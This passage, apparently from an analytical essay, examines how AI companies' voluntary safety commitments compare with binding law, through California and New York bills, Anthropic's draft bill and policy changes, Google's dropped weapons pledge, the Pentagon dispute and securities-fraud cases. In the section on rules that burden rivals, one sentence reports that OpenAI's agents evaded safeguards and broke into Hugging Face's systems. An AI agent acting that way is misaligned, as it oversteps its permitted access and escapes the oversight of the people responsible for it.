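| OpenAI, S.B. 1047 (2024) | Testing before release | Reasonable care, ability to shut down, statement of compliance | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Vetoed |
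| Anthropic, S.B. 1047 (2024) | Testing before release; a safety framework | The same | Asked for changes, then said benefits probably outweighed costs | Vetoed |
| OpenAI, S.B. 53 (2025) | A safety framework | Publish safety protocols, report critical incidents | Wanted other agreements to count as compliance, to avoid conflicting rules | Signed |
| Anthropic, S.B. 53 (2025) | A safety framework | The same | Supported; rivals might otherwise cut back | Signed |
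| Both, RAISE Act (2025) | Safety frameworks | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Welcomed the amended version; still wanted a federal standard | Signed |

The companies accepted laws that required them to publish their safety plans much more readily than a law that let a court decide whether they had taken enough care. This partly supports the critics' fourth claim, because the companies became reluctant when someone outside the company would judge whether they had kept a promise. It also fits Dana and Nadler's finding that existing corporate practice can help a law that requires the same practice. S.B. 53 passed partly because companies could hardly call its requirements impossible, though legislators had to give up much of S.B. 1047 to get it.

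### Federal preemption and campaign money

OpenAI's case for national rules raises a problem if Congress blocks state laws without replacing them. In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax bill. The freeze would have left safety frameworks as almost the only rules for catastrophic risks in the United States. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times. *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025) reports that he called it shortsighted because AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year pause. The Senate removed the freeze from the bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

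The dispute then moved into the 2026 elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It favoured a single national framework over separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta financed its own committees to support industry-friendly candidates in state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

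Brockman gave the money personally, so it would be unfair to treat the committee's campaign as OpenAI's policy. Still, a legislator considering whether to sponsor the next safety bill would probably pay more attention to the committee than to OpenAI's favorable comments on RAISE. Anthropic's donation is the clearest example of an AI company spending money for a purpose other than preventing regulation, though a company that pays to elect sympathetic legislators also gains influence over the laws they write.

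Congress had still not settled the question by December 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that federal AI legislation had largely stalled and that Democrats would take over both chambers in January. Democratic leaders had promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now be willing to cooperate.

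Most of the argument is now about how strong a federal law would have to be to justify preempting state laws. Companies can benefit even from a fairly demanding federal law if it stops states from passing stricter ones.

Senator Steve Padilla's office raised a similar worry within California. In *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, it accused OpenAI of using a ballot initiative to write limited protections for chatbot users into the state constitution, where legislators would find them very hard to strengthen. Padilla wrote the law the initiative would have built on, so he was defending his own work. But the simple model of codes leaves out the tactic he describes, since a company can also hold off a strict law by obtaining a mild one.

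### The Digital Omnibus

After the EU passed the AI Act, the law's critics in industry got another chance to change it through the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act and the data protection regulation. In January 2026, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the package was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies, and that the Commission had adopted the companies' main messages.

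The Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* records that Google, Meta and Microsoft did not answer when the centre asked for replies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, declined to comment on a second report in February, about lobbying against a planned law on addictive design in social media. Apple, Snap and TikTok were among those that replied to that report, and they rejected its claims.

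We can infer very little from a company's silence, and a resemblance between lobbyists' messages and the Commission's proposals does not prove that one caused the other. The Commission had another reason to postpone the high-risk requirements, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Many companies that wanted a delay were not American technology giants. In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause.

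The delay until December 2027 nevertheless suited companies that preferred to follow their own principles for longer. In the published replies, no company appears to have cited an ethics code as the reason for a delay. The episode is better evidence of ordinary lobbying over cost than of companies using ethics codes to avoid regulation.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, which had argued most publicly for binding rules, is the hardest case to classify. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei asked for a regulator of AI models like the one that certifies aircraft. He proposed that a qualified outside body be required to test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research, and that the government be able to stop a company from deploying a model that presented unacceptable risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block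 dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the mandatory testing he wanted went further than Trump's executive order on the subject.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evaded its developer's control.

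*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would check models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

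Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the main differences. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or official standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Before blocking a model, a court would have to weigh the harm to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

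The draft would also override the main state laws on advanced AI, including S.B. 53, RAISE and Illinois's S.B. 315, all three of which Amodei's essay credits Anthropic with helping to pass. The FRONTIER Act would override them too, but Anthropic's draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. And it would not allow the Commerce Department to set standards later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules as AI improved.

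Hashim grants that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment or automate AI research. It also went beyond S.B. 53 by requiring outside evaluation. The draft was weaker than what Amodei had publicly asked for, but it would have given evaluators and a court powers that no voluntary framework gives them.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's proposals written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped to see in law. He said the thresholds came from California's existing laws. He also said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but that the standard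 should not be so high that nobody used it. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws, and explained that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left both state and federal rules unconstrained.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had criticised the draft at length, replied that opening a negotiation with weak terms showed what Anthropic was prepared to accept. He thought the government needed to be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. He acknowledged that officials could abuse this power, and wrote that they had already used it informally against Anthropic's Fable 5 in a way that damaged relations with American allies. That experience gives Anthropic an understandable reason to want a judge involved, but it also has a commercial reason.

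Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published another essay with firmer proposals:

| | June 2026 essay | October 2026 draft bill | November 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | A government agency, or private bodies it authorises and inspects | Registered private evaluators, who can certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license |
| Who can block a model | The government, with protection against arbitrary decisions | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case | The government, through a defined administrative process |
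| What they can block | Deployment | Release or use | Release, and training or use inside the company |

Amodei also asked for evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Stanton quotes his view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defecting company could endanger the public. Amodei said that Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and that it had delayed training its next model from November to January. He argued that safeguards of this kind should be compulsory, whereas OpenAI had cited its own in 2022 to ask for an exemption.

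It is unclear which text better represents what Anthropic would accept. The November essay may reflect the company's real views, or it may be a response to the October criticism or to the election of a Congress more inclined to regulate. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, so nobody has yet had to choose between the two texts. A revised draft bill would be better evidence than another essay, because legislators can enact a bill.

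Hashim's most serious worry was that Anthropic's draft could forestall stronger regulation. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a weak statute could end the campaign for a strong one, as a code can. The statute would probably last longer than a code, but people may be less suspicious of a law than of a company's promise, and so stop asking for more after gaining very little.

### Rules that burden rivals

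Another suspicion is that large companies ask for regulation because smaller rivals will find it harder to comply with. Ochigame made this point about compliance teams, and Microsoft's support for a moderate facial recognition law in Washington is open to the same suspicion. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that favoured it.

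This suspicion fits some proposals better than others. It best fits Altman's licensing agency, since an established company could obtain a licence more easily than a newcomer. He wanted the agency to cover only the most powerful systems, which would have spared small firms until they became serious competitors. The suspicion fits the state laws poorly. S.B. 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a start-up would gain a small advantage over Anthropic. The evaluations in Anthropic's draft bill would probably have been cheap, and its critics complained about that.

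A company that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for strict and expensive rules, while one that wanted to avoid regulation would ask for weak rules or none. Critics can therefore explain almost any position by choosing whichever motive fits it. It is more informative to compare the text a company proposes with what it already does. If a rule would require the company itself to change and let an outsider judge the result, the proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation.

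Some legislators want both voluntary and binding promises. In 2026 Senator Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, jointly asked the leading developers for a voluntary agreement to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Wiener's office, describes the request, which followed reports that OpenAI's agents had evaded safeguards and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three had spent years trying to make such promises binding and evidently did not think another voluntary one would undo their work, but they insisted that it be independently verified.

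## What happens to a voluntary commitment when it becomes costly

The three legislators had good reason to insist on verification, because a company that writes its own promise can later interpret it more narrowly, rewrite it, or delete it. To repeal a statute, a legislature has to introduce a bill and hold a vote, which gives opponents some warning. A company can change a web page in an afternoon, and outsiders usually find out afterwards.

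A company's freedom to drop a voluntary promise matters little while the promise is easy to keep. A company with no plans to make weapons gives up nothing by promising not to make them. The promise restrains the company only once it wants to do what it promised not to do, which is also when it has the most reason to drop the promise.

People who understood that a company can withdraw its code would value the code less from the start. In the worked example based on Maxwell and colleagues' model, a code worth 40 to the public stopped a campaign for a law. If people expected the industry to withdraw the code halfway through its life, it would be worth only about 20 to them. The expected gain from campaigning would be 0.6 × (120 − 20) = 60, which exceeds the campaign's cost of 50, so they would campaign. A revocable code therefore prevents a law only if it is generous enough to make up for the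 risk of withdrawal, or if people forget that the company can withdraw it.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's 2018 principles listed applications the company would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons* quotes the main ones: technologies likely to cause "overall harm", weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone do so, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

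Even this wording left room for interpretation. Project Maven's software picked out vehicles in drone footage, which helps somebody decide whom to attack, but Google could say that its principal purpose was to analyse images. There is also no agreed list of international norms on surveillance. Google could therefore take on much military work without changing the wording. *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*, from Senator Markey's office, cites a 2021 Wired article about the company's renewed interest in the Pentagon.

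On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) compares the old principles with the new ones, in which Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the technology in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law. An outsider could have shown that Google had broken the old pledge by pointing to a weapon it had built. It is hard to think of a contract that would clearly break the new pledge, because Google decides how much oversight is appropriate.

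Google announced the new principles in a blog post about its work on responsible AI, without saying that it had dropped the list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, compared the page with earlier screenshots and established that the passage was gone. Markey complained that the closest the post came to mentioning the change was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly throughout development and deployment.

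In the post, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave reasons for revising the principles. They wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). They also described a "global competition" for AI leadership, as Fortune's *Google's AI views evolve in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape* (2025) reports, and argued that democracies should lead.

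These are serious reasons for helping a democratic country's armed forces, but they do little to justify dropping the limit on surveillance, because a democracy can compete in AI and still respect accepted norms. They also don't explain why Google replaced the ban on weapons with a general procedure instead of a narrower ban, such as one on weapons that choose their own targets.

Google had published the list during a staff protest, when it risked losing engineers if it promised nothing. By 2025, keeping the promise looked expensive. Reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Companies may abandon a pledge made under pressure once that pressure eases.

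### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy on what would happen if the company fell behind: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" until it could comply.

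Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update the policy has had. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now puts its specific plans in a published roadmap, whose goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

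Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, it had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Its example was a security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, that the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

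The last reason is the most important. Under the old policy, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when test results were uncertain, so uncertainty alone did not force it to give up its promise to pause. But if a company promises to pause until it meets an impossible standard, the pause will be permanent. Anthropic foresaw this and changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

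Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Changing the promise was more honest than keeping it in name only. Anthropic also explained its change at length, whereas Google left reporters to discover its own. But the result was much the same for anyone who had relied on the promise.

| | Google | Anthropic |
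|---|---|---|
| Old promise | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates accepted norms | Pause training if safeguards fall behind |
| New text | Appropriate oversight and due diligence | Public goals, regular risk reports, recommendations for the industry |
| Reasons given | Changing technology, global competition, democratic leadership in AI | Unclear tests, slow governments, safeguards no company can achieve alone |
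| How outsiders learned | Reporters compared versions of the page | The company announced it |

People outside Anthropic had relied on the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post about the new version, concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A reader replied that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the company was binding itself in this way, and had said that outsiders should hold it accountable. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI developer's safety commitments are worth anything.

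Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have worked fairly well as internal discipline and as a prototype for legislation before it became costly. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and laws such as California's S.B. 53 now require developers to publish one.

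The new version also adds an appendix on competitors and a promise to publish a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months. Outside experts will review these reports in certain circumstances, although the company said that its models at the time did not yet require this. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its own leaders judged both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this version after five weeks.

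### The statement against Anthropic

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It says the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, staff and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

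*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers gave the February decision to drop unilateral pauses as one of their main examples. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Thomas Metzinger, who had fought for red lines in the European Commission's expert group. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed, as did founders of companies that compete with Anthropic. With such different aims, the signatories probably did not all object to dropping the pauses.

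Anthropic announced the February change with a long explanation, so "quietly" is unfair. That explanation is also the company's fullest answer to the charge that it weakened its pledges. The company says it replaced promises it could not keep alone with ones it could. The complaint about branding is harder to answer, because Anthropic's reputation for caution, earned partly through the old policy, was still attracting customers and investors after the policy had changed.

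The statement says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but it singles out Anthropic because of how the company presents itself. If the developer that promises most is criticized most when it retreats, the others may learn to promise less. Yet public criticism is almost the only penalty for withdrawing a voluntary promise, and in this case it mattered little to investors. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day in a record initial public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

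### "If competitors are blazing ahead"

An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, which quotes the remark, adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation. Similarly, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has since April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

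The argument against pausing is roughly that it loses a developer customers, staff and investment while rivals keep going, so a dangerous model arrives at about the same time anyway. On this view, the pause makes the world no safer and leaves the most careful developer with less influence over what happens next.

The claim that the model would arrive at about the same time is doubtful, because rivals hurry partly in response to the leading companies and learn from what those companies release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. A developer that treats its rivals' pace as fixed ignores its own effect on them, which is probably large for a leading company and small for one far behind.

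Even if the argument is sound, it only shows that a company should not hold back alone. In the high-risk race that Han and colleagues modelled, each developer did better by cutting corners, whatever its rival did, but both did better if both were careful than if both cut corners. A developer in that position has good reason to break a promise that binds only itself, but just as much reason to want a rule that binds both. Anyone who accepts this excuse for dropping a voluntary commitment therefore accepts much of the case for a binding rule.

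We can therefore ask whether a company that uses the argument also supports such a rule. Anthropic does in part. It endorsed S.B. 53, and its chief executive has called for compulsory testing, but its draft bill asked for less. Anthropic also blames its change of policy on slow governments, though this excuse is weaker for any company that has helped to slow governments down.

Google's version of the argument is about competition between countries. A law in one country would not bind developers in another, so the rule would have to be an agreement between governments, which is much harder to get than a statute. But that difficulty doesn't make a company's own pledge any more durable.

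### How well companies keep their promises

Google and Anthropic are prominent cases and may be unrepresentative. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) attempts to measure compliance across the industry. It covers the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024 and scores each one on what it had publicly disclosed about its conduct, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

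OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was a little over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average in that area was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

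A zero means that the company had published nothing that earned a point, not that it left its weights unprotected. A developer may have good reason to keep its defences secret, and another could publish an impressive security plan and follow it badly. The scores are therefore much better evidence about transparency than about conduct. The study concludes that, two years after the companies made their commitments, what they have done to fulfil them remains highly uncertain from public information.

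It puts much of the blame on how the government designed the commitments. The wording often left unclear what a company had to do to satisfy them, and the White House created no mechanism to monitor companies or inform the public. This made the commitments easy to sign, and it also means that another team using a different rubric could reasonably reach different scores.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because they set a deadline. The sixteen original signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Nine months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies with a framework, including some that had only announced one. Several signatories had apparently missed the deadline, and no penalty followed.

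The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 is more recent, but it grades companies on safety in general rather than on each Seoul promise. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Both xAI and Mistral had signed at Seoul. The rankings also changed quickly. Since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Mistral objected to the index's method, telling Axios that it penalises developers who publish their models' weights, because those developers' customers decide which safety controls to build in (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This is a fair point about who applies the safeguards, but it would not explain why such a developer should test its models less before release. The institute also has a position in this debate, since its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement against Anthropic.

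A company scored against its own code can also raise its score by deleting the promises it broke. If it keeps seven of ten promises, it scores 70%, but if it then deletes the other three, it scores 100% without changing its conduct. A fixed text such as the White House commitments avoids this problem, since no single signatory can rewrite it. Scores also don't measure how much a promise achieved, because a company may get full marks for testing it would have done anyway. Cases in which a company plainly wanted or badly needed to do what it had promised not to do are more useful evidence.

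### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The strongest example in favour of voluntary commitments also involves Anthropic. In 2025 it won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. It let the armed forces use its Claude models for many purposes, but its terms excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

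Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in either of the excluded uses but would not let a supplier set limits on military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused, the same week it dropped its commitment to pause.

In response, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. He also told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. The company's executives told a court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

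Hours after the deadline passed, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement respected similar limits, although it allowed use for all lawful purposes. After criticism, the company revised the wording on surveillance, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic. Other technology companies were more supportive of Anthropic. Dobrygowski (2026), in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, describes an unlikely coalition behind Anthropic's lawsuits that included giant technology platforms, AI researchers and theologians.

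Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government's measures were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order permanently blocks the supply chain risk label, the instruction to federal agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The Pentagon can still decide that Anthropic's restrictions make Claude unsuitable and buy from someone else.

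The federal appeals court in Washington heard a separate, narrower case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported on 25 September that the court had found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was considering its options. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, written for a conservative legal blog, took the central point to be that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Together, the rulings seem to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain, but not to let the government punish the company more widely for refusing.

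This case is hard to reconcile with the view that ethics codes never restrain a company. Anthropic kept a specific promise against the wishes of a very powerful customer and accepted large losses that a small contract change would have avoided. The promise also went beyond the law. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so the two limits mattered because Congress had not clearly written them into statute. This is close to the role Floridi gives self-regulation, which is to rule out things the law permits.

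Anthropic refused even though the argument about competitors applied here too. The Pentagon could get a similar model elsewhere, and OpenAI supplied one almost at once. A company can evidently keep a promise its rivals have not made, so when it says it cannot hold back alone, it is partly judging which promises are worth the disadvantage.

Refusing the Pentagon put a valuable line of business at risk, but a long pause in training could have ended Anthropic's position as a leading developer. The refusal also brought public sympathy and new users. A promise not to do something is easier to keep than a promise to reach a standard of security that nobody has yet achieved.

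Dobrygowski argues instead that the dispute was about who decides what is right when armed forces use AI, and that such decisions are too important to leave to investors and chief executives. On this view, it was fortunate that Anthropic held firm, but Americans' protection from mass surveillance should not depend on one supplier's terms of use. Anthropic could relax those terms at any time, as it and others had already relaxed their earlier bans on military work.

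### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a joint declaration at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The text is in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The American and Chinese governments, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

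| Promise | Who makes it | Condition or qualification | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply strictly with rigorous safety standards, with independent evaluation | All signatories | National authorities must have set or recognised the standards | None |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | None stated | None |
| Support outside evaluation of models | Developers | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices | None |
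| Have a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Developers | Covers operations within their control | None |
| Share information about serious incidents | All signatories | They "recognize the value" of better arrangements | None |
| Offer whistleblowers secure channels | Governments | Concerns must rest on reasonable grounds | None |

The strongest-sounding promise, to comply with safety standards, applies only where a national authority has set some, and it adds little where the law already requires compliance. The promise on outside evaluation lets a developer keep its existing arrangements. The shutdown mechanism is more concrete, because it covers models that a company uses only internally and an inspector could ask to see it, although no signatory has to let an inspector in.

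The declaration sets no deadlines, so nobody can say when a signatory has failed to deliver. In this respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which made it possible to see who was late. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth. A defender could reply that the signatories also agreed on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, and that governments can use the text as a starting point, in which case it would matter mainly as a step towards law.

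### Proposed limits on capability

OpenAI put forward the most ambitious idea later that month. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

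Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight each time, its perplexity is 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Under a limit, no developer could go below a set perplexity until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. Developers already calculate perplexity routinely, and they could compare results if they all used the same text and counted words the same way.

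Perplexity is an imperfect measure, though, because developers also improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could make their models as powerful as before while still complying with the limit.

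The proposal addresses the complaint that one company cannot hold back alone, because it would apply to every developer that joined, but it does not yet bind any of them. OpenAI has asked others to agree to limits but has not committed to stop at a particular value by a particular date. Developers that stayed out could carry on, so the companies that joined would soon have the same reason to leave that Anthropic gave in February.

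Turning such limits into law would solve that problem within a country, but the work has barely started. Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, after Amodei had published an essay on pacing AI development. Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that some of the ideas in it were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how they can be converted into policy language".

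## When courts and regulators can enforce an ethics code

Laws against fraud and deception already cover some of what companies say about their own conduct, so a court can consider a promise that has not been written into law. In the United States, courts usually dismiss lawsuits over general statements about integrity, but a company that breaks a specific promise can face serious penalties.

### Statements too vague to be false

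Shareholders who sue an American company for fraud must show that it made a false or misleading statement and that the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important. Lawyers call statements that are too general to meet this test "puffery". A café that advertises the best coffee in town is puffing, because no customer takes the claim as fact.

In 2006, Hewlett-Packard admitted that investigators working for it had impersonated directors and journalists to get their phone records. It then promoted a revised code of conduct, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, spoke publicly about the company's high ethical standards. Hurd resigned in August 2010, after an inquiry into his relationship with a contractor found inaccurate expense reports, and the share price fell sharply. A union pension fund sued, arguing that HP and Hurd had misled investors by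 promoting a code that Hurd was breaking.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the pension fund's securities fraud claim in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard*. The D&O Diary (2017), a blog on lawsuits against company directors, explains that the three judges considered a code of conduct "inherently aspirational", so nobody could objectively verify HP's statements about it. The judges also feared that a ruling for the fund could turn almost any corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud.

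The health insurer Cigna won a similar case two years later. In 2012 it had bought HealthSpring, which insured people under the government's Medicare programme. In its 2014 code of ethics, Cigna described a responsibility "to act with integrity in all we do", and in its annual report it said it had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules. Between April 2014 and December 2015, the Medicare authorities sent the company more than 75 notices about violations. In January 2016 they barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Cigna's shares fell, and investors sued.

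In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Cabranes (2019) wrote for the Second Circuit appeals court that the code's statements were "a textbook example of 'puffery'". He thought the annual reports were also too tentative to mislead anyone, because they stressed how complicated the rules were. He contrasted them with a prospectus from the Chinese solar panel maker JinkoSolar, over which the same court had let investors sue in 2014. The prospectus had described the company's pollution equipment, said that environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day, and reported that the company had paid no penalties.

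JinkoSolar faced a greater legal risk than Cigna because it had told investors more. The law firm Dorsey (2019) observed that the court had in effect advised companies on how to describe their compliance policies. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer Google's 2025 promise of "appropriate human oversight" to its 2018 promise not to build weapons, even if the company's plans had stayed the same.

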